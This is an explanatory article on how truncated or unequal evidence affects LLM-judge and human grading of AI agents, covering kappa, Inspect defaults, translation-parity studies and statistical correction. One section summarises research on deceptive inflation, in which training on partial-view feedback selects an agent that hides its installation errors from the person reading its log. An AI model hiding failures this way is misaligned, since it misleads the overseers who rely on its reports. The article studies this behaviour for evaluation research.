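# Validity of LLM-judge scores when graders see different or truncated evidence

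## What graders see and why their views differ

In an evaluation, an AI system attempts a set of tasks, and a person or program scores the attempts. A short program can score a task that has one exact answer. Open-ended work, such as a customer conversation or a research report, has no such answer, and having people read it all is slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore give much of the scoring to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another system's output or to pass or fail it.

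An ordinary LLM judge sees only what its prompt contains. This is rarely a problem when it grades a chatbot's answer to a single question, because the question and answer are the whole interaction. But an AI agent calls tools, reads the results and changes records before it writes a closing message, and the full transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. Many graders, human or machine, receive only part of it, and not all receive the same part. Evaluators disagree about what to do with the resulting scores. Some would discard them, some would correct them statistically, some cut the evidence down on purpose, and others pool several graders and hope that the errors caused by missing evidence cancel out.

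In an invented run, a written policy requires a shop's support agent to look up the delivery date before any refund and confirm that the order arrived within the last 30 days. A customer asks for a refund on a kettle. The agent asks for the order number, opens the product page, refunds $60 without looking up the delivery date, and sends a friendly message saying the money is on its way. Four graders then score the run for compliance with the refund policy.

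| What the grader receives | Sign of the skipped check | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's request and the final reply | None: the reply would read the same after a proper check | Pass |
| The start and end of the transcript, without the middle | A gap that may or may not have held the check | Pass, or a guess |
| The full transcript, without the policy | A refund with no date lookup before it, and no rule against that | Depends on what the grader assumes about refunds |
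| The full transcript and the policy | The rule, and a refund that breaks it | Fail |

Grading from the trimmed transcript works less well here than one might expect, because the fault is an omission. A grader can catch a wrong refund amount from the one step where it appears, but it needs every step before the refund to establish that the agent never checked the date.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a real counterpart to this run using a simulated support desk. A program injects one faulty step into a correct run. Some of these faults leave the agent's reply unchanged, and one of the judges sees only the request and that reply.

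### The terms

A transcript, which much of the literature calls a trajectory, is the full record of a run: messages, tool calls, tool results, any recorded reasoning, and the final answer. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human checks on judges' critiques, a trajectory is the combined list of user messages, assistant messages with their tool calls, and tool outputs. But *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that files, database records and the state of a screen can lie outside the text, and that they may contradict a transcript that looks complete.

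A grader's view is the part of the transcript it receives, together with any policy or reference answer. You et al. write the ordinary LLM judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item being evaluated, C is the supplied context (such as a rubric, reference answer or partial trace) and ŷ is the verdict. The view is the pair (x, C), and nothing outside it can affect the verdict. So if two runs produce the same x and C, the judge is equally likely to flag either one, however different the runs were.

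A fault is an error or violation that the grader is supposed to flag. Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs that a grader flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it doesn't flag. The false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. Some faults don't change what a grader sees, as with the skipped date check and the reply-only grader. For these view-blind faults, sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate on the matching clean runs, apart from chance variation. A grader that flags half of the clean runs will also flag about half of the faulty ones, even though it can't detect the fault. Mohammadi therefore uses the difference between the two rates, called paired discrimination, which is zero for any view-blind fault, again apart from chance variation.

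Reliability is the extent to which repeated or parallel gradings give the same score. Validity is the extent to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality. A judge that sees only the reply might pass the kettle run 100 times out of 100, which is perfect reliability. That score may well be a valid measure of courtesy, but it is not a valid measure of policy compliance. Because validity depends on how a score is used, it makes little sense to call a judge valid without naming the use.

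### Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of runs on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share expected if each grader kept its own pass rate but assigned its verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge that sees only the reply and a grader that sees the full transcript and policy score the same 100 runs.

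| | Full-view grader passes | Full-view grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only judge passes | 80 | 12 | 92 |
| Reply-only judge fails | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 84 runs, so p_o = 0.84. By chance they would both pass 0.92 × 0.84 = 0.773 of the runs and both fail 0.08 × 0.16 = 0.013, so p_e = 0.786. Kappa is then 0.054 / 0.214, or about 0.25. It is low despite the 84% agreement because both graders pass most runs and would often agree by chance. Had each of them passed half the runs and still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.68. If the full-view verdicts are right, the reply-only judge has a sensitivity of 25% (4 of 16 failures) and a specificity of 95% (80 of 84 passes).

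Human annotators show the same pattern. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators agreed on 74% of their policy-compliance labels, but their kappa was only 0.31. Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so two judges who see only the reply could reach a kappa of 1 and both wrongly pass the kettle run.

### How views come to differ

Evaluators sometimes deliberately limit the information they give a judge. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, tested agents that search a long memory of past conversations. Their judge receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's final answer, but not the retrieved evidence or the number of memory searches, because the researchers count searches separately and want the correctness score to be independent of that count.

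More often the cause is length. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Huawei that fits each trajectory into a fixed budget, set at 50,000 characters in the paper's tests. In one of the two test sets, trajectories ran from 9,185 to 360,899 characters, averaging 82,607. The system keeps the steps in order, compacts tool results, removes repeated text, and then shortens results that its rules mark as normal before those marked as warnings or errors. In the kettle run, a skipped lookup would probably still show, since the calls stay in place. If the lookup returned a date 45 days old and the agent gave a refund anyway, the date would be more at risk of being cut, because a result with no error message would count as normal and be among the first shortened.

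Simpler methods cap each tool result and then remove the middle of whatever is still too long. Im's judge received the first 600 characters of each tool result, and only the beginning and end of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. *StopLoss* (2026) sets tighter limits for a small model that monitors an agent at work and predicts whether it will fail. That model receives at most three steps at a time, with each action cut to 700 characters and each observation to 900. If the sequence still exceeds 1,600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), more text is removed from the middle.

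Some evidence is cut before grading begins. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), limits a tool's output to 16,384 bytes by default, according to UK AISI's *Options*. The limit applies during the run, so the agent works from the shortened output, and a grader who reads every message sees no more of it than the agent did.

Splitting a transcript avoids cutting it, but each judgment then rests on only part of the evidence. Inspect Scout, a companion tool for analysing transcripts, divides any transcript that exceeds the judge's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) into segments. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, the judge model reads each segment independently with the same prompt, and a rule then merges the answers, for instance by reporting a problem if any segment showed one. A second model can merge them instead,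 but it works from the segments' answers and explanations, not from the transcript. This makes a skipped check hard to detect, because the segment with the refund may not show whether the check took place earlier, and the earlier segment doesn't show that a refund followed.

Agents that operate a computer screen leave screenshots, which take up far more room than text, so an evaluator can show the judge all of them or only a sample. *MyPCBench* (2026) shows the judge every screenshot in order, along with the complete action history, which is feasible because each run stops at 100 turns and produces one screenshot per turn. With longer runs, or a judge that accepts fewer images, the evaluator has to drop some screenshots and may lose the only one that shows a violation. Inspect also has a setting that leaves images out of the log, so a grader working from that log sees none. The agent may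 also see less than the grader does. By default, the computer tool in UK AISI's *inspect ai.tool* shows the tested model only one screenshot at a time, so a judge with the whole sequence may blame the agent for ignoring a screen it could no longer see.

How much of a model's reasoning is recorded depends on the company that supplies the model. Anthropic returns only a summary of its Claude models' reasoning, and many of those models return no reasoning text by default. For OpenAI's models, Inspect users can request a summary at several levels of detail, according to UK AISI's *Reasoning*. Inspect captures the reasoning directly when a model writes it between thinking markers, as some open-weight models do. A grader applying a criterion such as "the agent did not plan to mislead the user" therefore sees the full reasoning for one model and only a summary, or nothing, for another.

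Human graders often see more evidence than the LLM judge. Im's annotators read the policy document, but the plain version of the judge was not given it. A person checking a web page that an agent built will usually open it in a browser, where a broken layout is obvious, while a text-only judge gets the code. Any comparison between the two then measures differences in evidence as well as in judgement.

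### What Inspect gives a grader by default

Defaults matter because many evaluators never change them. Inspect has two built-in graders for open-ended answers, one that judges an answer's quality and one that checks whether it contains a given fact. UK AISI's *Model Grading* states that, by default, both receive the original input, the tested model's final answer, the grading criterion and instructions for formatting the grade. They don't receive the messages and tool calls in between, so for the kettle run they would have the reply-only view.

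When a user turns on Inspect's include_history setting, the full chat history replaces the original input, and the final answer still appears separately as the submission. A user can also supply a function that sets how much of the history to present, so two teams that both report using "history" may have given their judges different amounts of it. If a user supplies several grader models, Inspect takes a majority vote, but all the models receive the same view. Inspect fills in the grading criterion from the dataset's target field, so if that field is empty, the judge receives a blank criterion.

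Inspect Scout has the opposite default. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* describes its standard scanner, which keeps tool calls and reasoning but removes system messages, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation begins. Developers often put the policy in these messages, so on the kettle run, a judge using this default would see every step the agent took but quite possibly not the rule those steps should be checked against. Other settings remove reasoning or tool use, and a filter can limit the view to assistant messages.

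A single results file can hold side-by-side scores based on quite different parts of the same run. UK AISI documents how to run a Scout scanner as a scorer alongside Inspect's ordinary ones, with its output stored and averaged like any other score.

### Three situations that look alike

"The graders had incomplete evidence" can describe three different problems, which some invented rates help to separate. Suppose 20% of runs contain a fault. A judge flags 80% of the runs whose fault it can see and 10% of all other runs, both clean runs and runs whose fault is hidden from it. With a full view, it flags 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24% of runs. With a view that hides half the faults, it flags 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%.

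When all graders share the same incomplete view, two equally faulty systems both come out at a 17% fault rate. That rate is too low, but the comparison is fair as long as both systems' faults are equally visible. If graders see replies but not tool calls, an agent that goes wrong in its tool calls will look better than one that goes wrong in its replies, and adding graders with the same view cannot correct this. A narrow view can still be complete for some questions. The judge used by Shao and colleagues has enough evidence to decide whether an answer matches a reference, but its score would be poor evidence that the agent found the answer in its memory rather than guessing.

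Graders of the same run may also be shown different evidence. In this example, one grader reports 24% and the other 17% on identical runs, and the whole gap comes from the difference in evidence rather than from leniency in the second grader. Real cases are harder to interpret because a human annotator and an LLM judge usually differ in what they know and how they judge, as well as in what they see. Giving the same grader both sets of evidence can separate the effect of the evidence from these other causes, which a disagreement rate alone cannot do.

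A false finding is most likely in the remaining situation, where the judge sees different systems' runs under different views. If one system gets the full view and an equivalent system gets the half-blind one, the results are 24% and 17%, and the second looks safer. Even with the same judge and prompt, a fixed length limit can cause this when one agent is wordier than another. In the test set used by Phan and colleagues, the shortest trajectory would fit into the budget five times, while only about 14% of the longest one's characters fit. A change of model version can also cause it. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, so a team that ran the same judge on the reasoning of both would have compared full text with summaries.

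## The case for discarding scores from unequal views

Evaluators who would discard these scores argue that a grader with a narrow view measures something different from a grader with the full view. In the kettle run, a reply-only score measures how the closing message reads, while a full-view score measures whether the agent followed the refund policy, so an average of the two measures neither. They conclude that evaluators shouldn't pool scores from different views into one rate or use them to rank systems, however good the graders are.

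### Why a better grader doesn't help

The argument starts from a clean run r₀ and a copy r₁ that is identical except for one fault. Let V(r) be the grader's view of a run r.

1. The verdict depends only on the view. The probability that the grader flags a run is therefore some function of the view, f(V(r)). Strong and weak graders have different functions f.
2. The fault leaves the view unchanged, so V(r₁) = V(r₀).
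3. It follows that f(V(r₁)) = f(V(r₀)), so the expected paired discrimination is zero.

This holds for any f. A stronger model or a more careful prompt changes f, but both flag rates change by the same amount, so their difference stays at zero. Mohammadi confirmed this in a fault-injection test, where a judge that saw only the reply gave both runs the same verdict, confidence and explanation in all 151 pairs with identical views.

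The argument depends on the assumption in step 1, which can fail. A judge with tools might open the shop's access log and find that nobody looked up the order. A person who has already read the full transcript still knows what it said when grading the reply-only version. General knowledge of the agent doesn't help, though. A grader who knows that this agent skips the check in three runs out of ten might guess the overall fault rate correctly, but it can't tell which runs are faulty, so it flags faulty and clean runs at the same rate.

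The argument also doesn't cover faults that stay visible. If the agent refunds the wrong amount and quotes that amount in its reply, a good grader that sees only the reply can catch the error, but a poor one may miss it. If the view hides a share h of all faults and the grader's paired discrimination on the rest is d, its overall discrimination is (1 − h)d. Even a flawless grader can therefore reach only 0.5 when the view hides half of the faults. Logic alone can't determine h. In Mohammadi's test set, 200 of the 300 faults left the reply unchanged, but that share resulted from the design of the fault injector and doesn't indicate how often real agents fail invisibly.

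Real runs also don't come in pairs that differ only in the fault, and an agent that skips a check may write its reply differently too. When Mohammadi let a language model handle 60 support cases, none of its replies matched the scripted agent's word for word. A reply may therefore hint at a fault that it doesn't state. Suppose replies are curt in 60% of the runs where the agent skipped the check and in 40% of the runs where it didn't. A reply-only grader that flags every curt reply will flag faulty runs 20 percentage points more often than clean ones, and no grader can do better using curtness alone. This detection is weak and would fail on another agent that stays polite when it skips checks.

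### What the score is a measure of

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested people. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used "construct" for an attribute, such as anxiety, that a test is supposed to reflect but that no single observation defines. They considered a proposal to treat two tests as one whenever the new test predicts scores on the old one, and accepted it only where the two correlate so closely that neither has any appreciable reliable variance of its own. Otherwise, researchers must keep the two variables separate or collect evidence that both reflect the same construct.

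Faults that only some graders can see produce the kind of separate variance that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. Competent full-view graders will consistently fail the kettle run and reply-only graders will mostly pass it, so the disagreement is systematic and won't average out.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) gave the two ways a score can go wrong their usual names, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Construct underrepresentation means that an assessment leaves out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something else affects the score. A reply-only compliance score can have both problems, because it leaves out the date check and may reflect the tone of the message. Messick applied these ideas to performance ratings as well as written tests, so they extend fairly easily to graders.

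Unequal views can make a worse system rank above a better one. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, which flags 80% of runs with a visible fault and 10% of all others, grades two systems. System A has faults in 20% of its runs, and the judge gets its full transcripts. System B has faults in 30% of its runs, but the judge gets trimmed transcripts that hide half of those faults. On average, the judge flags 24% of A's runs and 20.5% of B's, so B ranks higher even though it has more faults.

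| | True fault rate | View | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20% | Full | 24% |
| System B | 30% | Hides half of the faults | 20.5% |

B's fault rate is 50% higher than A's, yet B looks safer. Grading more runs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. Pooling scores from full and trimmed transcripts has a related defect. If a length limit trims some of a system's transcripts, the system's pooled fault rate depends on how many are trimmed, and it can fall from one month to the next because the agent has become wordier.

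Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways, because a well-supported theory connects the methods. Messick wrote that underrepresentation and irrelevant variance are present in every assessment, so an evaluator who discarded every affected score would have none left. Neither source supports the rule that a different procedure always means a different measurement. But anyone who wants to pool scores from two views still has to show that they measure the same thing, and until then the scores should be reported separately.

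Messick argued that validity applies to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. The evaluator can therefore keep a score from a grader who saw only the reply, but leave it out of the compliance ranking.

A full-view score needs support too. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a researcher who checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. They noted that even a routine report would describe how much contact the psychiatrist had with the patients, because readers need this to decide whether the ratings are a good standard. Evaluation reports that give a judge's agreement with human labels often need to describe what the humans saw for the same reason.

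### The translation scores that changed with the view

Machine translation has a well-documented case of a headline result that depended on what the graders saw. In 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan reported that its system had reached parity with professional translators on Chinese-to-English news. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the two. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time, in random order.

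Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that this view was hiding a difference. They hired professional translators, showed them the human and machine versions side by side, and asked them to pick the better one or call a tie. Raters judged both isolated sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. Four raters saw the Chinese original and judged adequacy, or how well the English conveys its meaning. Another group saw only the English and judged fluency. To catch careless raters, the researchers scrambled the words of one translation in a few pairs.

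| Question and unit | Human better | Machine better | Tie | Human share, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 86 | 103 | 19 | 46% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 104 | 74 | 22 | 58% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 106 | 66 | 36 | 62% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 99 | 44 | 57 | 69% |

Adequacy raters who saw single sentences chose the human translation in 86 of 189 decided comparisons, which doesn't differ significantly from an even split (p = 0.244). Those who saw whole documents chose it in 104 of 178, a significant preference (p < 0.05). Rater agreement didn't show this change, since kappa for adequacy was almost the same on sentences (0.14) and documents (0.13).

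A significant result next to a non-significant one is weak evidence that the view made the difference. Compared directly, the two adequacy shares are 13 points apart, or about 2.5 standard errors, but that calculation treats every rating as independent, and only four people supplied them. The results for individual raters are more convincing. Two adequacy raters count in both rows, and both chose the human version more often when comparing documents, which a change of raters can't explain. One chose it in 42% of decided sentence comparisons and 48% of decided document comparisons, and the other went from 50% to 71%.

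Läubli and his co-authors also looked at articles where the sentence verdicts were mixed but raters strongly preferred the human version of the whole document. In one article about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine gave it three different names in six sentences. A rater who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice the inconsistency.

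A follow-up by Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, suggests that faults of this type explain only part of the result. One of the team, a bilingual speaker who didn't know which translation was which, classified the errors in 150 sentences and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the human's. This supports the document-level verdict that the human version was better, which the 2018 study had assumed from the start. But only 12 of the machine's sentences had an error in the category reserved for problems that show up only in wider context. Some of the errors in names were also inconsistencies, but most of the machine's faults were things like wrong words and omissions, which a rater can spot in a single sentence. Seeing the document probably helped raters notice these faults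 as well as the ones that the sentence view had hidden completely.

In the 2018 study, the researchers also discarded half of the sentence ratings they had collected. These came from four raters who had judged sentences from documents they had also read in full, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the raters had used what they remembered. Step 1 of the formal argument had failed, because the verdicts might no longer depend on the sentence view alone.

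In the published counts, the two excluded adequacy raters preferred the human version in 98 of 174 decided comparisons, or 56%. This is much closer to the document result than the 46% from the raters who stayed in. Pooling all four would have given 184 of 363, almost an even split. The adequacy gap looks like an effect of the wider view, but the fluency scores differ in the opposite direction. The excluded fluency raters preferred the human version in 92 of 164 comparisons, or 56%, against 62% for those who stayed in. With two raters in each group, personal taste could produce either gap. Excluding the raters was sound even without proof that their scores were wrong, because nobody could tell which view the scores came from.

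Later results show that the effect of a wider view varies with the material. In the 2020 paper, Läubli and colleagues compared the same machine output with a second professional translation, which an editor had polished heavily for fluency. This time raters favoured the human translation in 57% of decided adequacy judgements on sentences and 55% on documents, so the gap didn't widen. The polished translation was missing words that affected the meaning in 62 of 150 sentences, against 22 for the first human translation. A rater with the Chinese sentence alongside can spot a missing word without the rest of the article.

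The annual Conference on Machine Translation gave its raters document context in 2019, and the gap between human and machine translation in English-to-Czech grew as raters saw more of the text. In average standardised scores, the gap was 11–22% when raters scored segments alone, 24% when they scored segments with the document available, and 39% when they scored whole documents.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, reached a similar verdict on the parity claim in a different way. Their five raters all saw sentences in order, with the neighbouring source sentences on screen, so the study can't isolate the effect of context. It does show two other weaknesses in the original evaluation. Human translations were significantly better than machine translations on articles first written in Chinese, but not on articles translated into Chinese from English, which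 made up half of the original test set. Professional translators also distinguished human from machine translations more sharply than non-professionals did. The narrow view was therefore one of several reasons for the parity result, and fixing it alone might not have been enough.

### When the system learns from the score

In the cases so far, the view changed but the faults stayed in the same place. Training a system on scores from a partial view can change where the faults occur. Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when those people see only part of what the system did, in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

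In their model, a person reads a log, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the run by its average value over the possibilities. In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and a working CUDA installation earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A failure hidden this way loses 6 points, because the user dislikes not being told. If the log shows the drivers but nothing about CUDA, the person thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure and that it never tried to install CUDA.

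| What happened | True value | Value to the person reading the log |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA both install | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | −2 |
| Agent installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |

The last two rows leave the same log, so the person gives both −2, the average of −5 and 1. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half of the time. An agent that logs openly is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 points on average, and the person's scores for it also average 3.5. An agent that hides errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but the person's scores for it average 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training on this feedback therefore selects the agent that hides its errors. To prevent this, the person would need to be more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

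Lang and his co-authors call this deceptive inflation: the system looks better than the alternative because people overestimate it more. The opposite failing is overjustification, where the system gives up real value so that people won't underestimate it. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the person is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to prove that it did the work by printing long logs that the person doesn't want to read. They prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, and training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, that behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The comparison is with any truly best behaviour that doesn't look best.

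The error from a narrow view can differ between systems. A support agent trained on reply-only scores would be rewarded for writing reassuring replies but not for checking delivery dates. The same reply-only judge would then overrate that agent more than it would overrate an agent trained another way, so subtracting a fixed amount from every reply-only score wouldn't correct the ranking.

The result is limited to systems trained on the scores, since a one-off evaluation of a finished system doesn't create the incentive. The examples are tiny, and the experiments use a formula in place of a person. The problem also disappears if the person knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly. That condition is unrealistic, but it shows that the harm comes from mistaken beliefs about what the view leaves out.

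Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the person could see and believe. It then found the best behaviour in three of four test cases, though they attributed one of the three successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA case above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the algorithm cannot learn from feedback whether the person values the two differently. Knowing what a grader saw can therefore make some scores from partial views usable, which is a reason not to discard them all.

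### What discarding costs

Discarding scores loses data, and discarding the runs as well can do more harm than keeping the bad scores. The risk is clearest when runs exceed a length limit, because long runs often come from hard tasks or from agents that got into difficulty. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 runs are short and 10% of them contain a fault, while the other 300 are too long for the judge and 40% of them contain a fault. Suppose also that the judge flags every fault it sees and nothing else, and that truncation hides half of the faults in long runs.

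| Treatment of the 300 long runs | Reported fault rate |
|---|---|
| Grade them in full | 19% |
| Keep the truncated scores | 13% |
| Drop the runs | 10% |

Dropping the long runs gives the worst answer of the three. It also makes comparisons between agents less fair, because a wordy agent loses more of its hard tasks than a terse one and may look better as a result. An evaluator could compare agents only on tasks where both stayed under the limit. That would be fairer, but it would leave out the long tasks, which are often the ones people worry about most.

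The best defense of discarding is to throw out the score but keep the run. The translation researchers did this when one fluency rater did badly on the scrambled items. They dropped that rater's document scores and hired another translator to rate the same documents, so the sample stayed intact. They didn't replace the four sets of sentence scores, but this loss was less serious than dropping long runs. It depended on which documents a rater had happened to read, not on the quality of the translations, so it reduced precision without introducing an obvious bias.

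Regrading costs money. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk noted that moving from sentences to documents multiplies the cost of a given number of ratings by the average document length, which was about eight sentences in their material. The ratio of a full agent transcript to its final reply can be far higher. Sometimes the evidence no longer exists, for example because a supplier returned only a summary of the model's reasoning or the screenshots were not logged. The evaluator can then report how many runs have no valid score and calculate how much they could change the result. With 300 of the 1,000 runs unscored, the fault rate in the example could be anything from 7% to 37%. A range that wide will rarely show which of two systems is better, and narrowing it requires assumptions about the missing evidence that a strict discard rule was meant to avoid.

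## The case for adjusting scores statistically

Evaluators who prefer to adjust the scores accept that they need assumptions about the missing evidence, but try to replace as many as possible with data. They treat a verdict from a partial view as an imperfect measurement of the verdict a full-view grader would have reached. Most runs lack a full-view verdict, but the evaluator can obtain one for some of them. In a typical design, an LLM judge scores 1,000 runs from trimmed transcripts, and careful graders then re-grade 200 of them with the whole transcript and the policy. The evaluator compares the two verdicts on each of those 200 runs to estimate the errors the trimmed view causes, then uses that estimate to correct the rate for all 1,000 runs.

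Statistical adjustment answers part of the objection that different views measure different things. The evaluator names one target, the full-view failure rate, and uses every other score only as evidence about it. But the corrected rate doesn't identify which runs have hidden faults. It also depends on accurate re-grades. If the re-graders overlook skipped checks too, the corrected rate will be too low, and the calculation won't show the error.

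### Why evidence goes missing

Which corrections are available depends on why the evidence is missing. The statistician Donald Rubin set out the standard classification in 1976.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance of losing them does not depend on the case. For example, a logging server might lose 5% of transcripts regardless of their content. The remaining runs are then a fair sample, and their failure rate is a good estimate of the rate for all runs.

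Data are called "missing at random", somewhat misleadingly, when the chance of losing them depends only on things the evaluator has recorded for every run. Suppose the server loses 5% of short transcripts and 30% of long ones, regardless of their content. Long runs are then underrepresented in the remaining data, but those that remain are still representative of those lost. The evaluator can calculate the failure rate separately for short and long runs, then weight each rate by the total number of runs of that length, including the lost ones.

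Data are missing not at random when the chance of losing them depends on the missing information itself, even among runs with the same recorded data. This happens in the CUDA example from Lang and colleagues, where an agent that has switched off error messages leaves a silent log only when the installation fails.

Truncation by length is almost never completely random, since long runs tend to be the troubled ones. Length is recorded for every run, but weighting by it doesn't work under a strict limit, which truncates every run above it and leaves no complete long runs to represent the rest. The evaluator would have to extrapolate from short runs. Re-grading a random sample of the long runs in full solves this if the full transcripts still exist. Caps on individual tool results can be harder to handle, because a failing command may print thousands of lines, and the cap can then remove the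 most text where something went wrong.

LLM judges can fail to grade an output even when the evidence is complete. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that 9.7% of about 193,000 model outputs received no label because the judges produced no usable one, and that smaller judges failed more often. If difficult outputs caused these failures, dropping the unlabelled outputs would make the evaluated system look better than it is.

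### Correcting for known error rates

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. The judge flags some faulty runs correctly and some clean runs by mistake, so if θ is the true fault rate:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

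Collecting the terms in θ gives:

observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ then gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 30% of runs, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80. The corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. In 1,000 runs, that means 250 are faulty. The judge flags 150 of those and 150 of the 750 clean runs, which makes 300 flags in all. The raw rate is too high even though the judge misses 40% of the faults.

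The correction can also make scores from unequal views comparable. In the earlier example, 20% of runs contained a fault, and the same judge flagged 24% of runs with the full view and 17% with a view that hid half of the faults. Its specificity is 0.90 in both cases, but the narrower view lowers its sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.45. Both corrected rates are 20% (0.14 / 0.70 for the full view and 0.07 / 0.35 for the narrower one). The correction also fixes the misleading ranking of systems A and B, because B's reported 20.5% becomes 30%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates for each view can therefore keep both sets of scores.

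The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is Youden's J. It equals sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, so when all the faults are view-blind it is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. In that case, a judge with a 20% false-alarm rate would flag 20% of runs whether 1% or 90% of them were faulty, so its flags can't be used to estimate the true rate.

The correction becomes unreliable well before J reaches zero. Suppose that 25% of runs are faulty and that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.22 and a specificity of 0.80. Then J is 0.02, and the judge flags 20.5% of runs. With the correct error rates, the corrected estimate of the share of faulty runs is 0.005 / 0.02 = 25%. If the evaluator estimates the specificity as 0.81 instead, the corrected estimate is 0.015 / 0.03 = 50%. In the earlier example, where J was 0.40, the same one-point mistake would have changed the estimate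 from 25% to 27%.

The variance formula used by Lee and colleagues shows the same thing:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs that only the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of clean and faulty runs among the re-grades. Halving J doubles the standard error if everything else stays the same. Having the judge score more runs shrinks only the first term, so beyond some point only more re-grades help.

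In simulations with 1,000 judged cases and 200 human-labelled ones, Lee and colleagues found that the usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. The corrected 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

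With intervals this wide, the judge may not be worth using, because the evaluator could report the failure rate among the human-labelled cases instead. Lee and colleagues compared the two options for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and the human labels alone gave a more precise estimate every time. Under their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85% for its corrected scores to be more precise, even in the most favourable case. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. These judges saw the same answers that people had compared, and truncating those answers would only have lowered the judges' sensitivity.

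An evaluator with few re-grades can gain precision by assuming limits on the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that this approach lowers variance but also introduces a small bias.

### When error rates differ between systems

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the re-graded runs as on the rest. The fault rate may differ, so an evaluator can estimate the judge's error rates from a set with an unusually high share of faults, such as one from a fault-injection test. But faults must be hidden from the judge as often in that set as in the real runs, and injected faults like Mohammadi's may not be.

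Reusing one set of error rates for every system can make a comparison less accurate than the raw scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models answering biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Separate error rates for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

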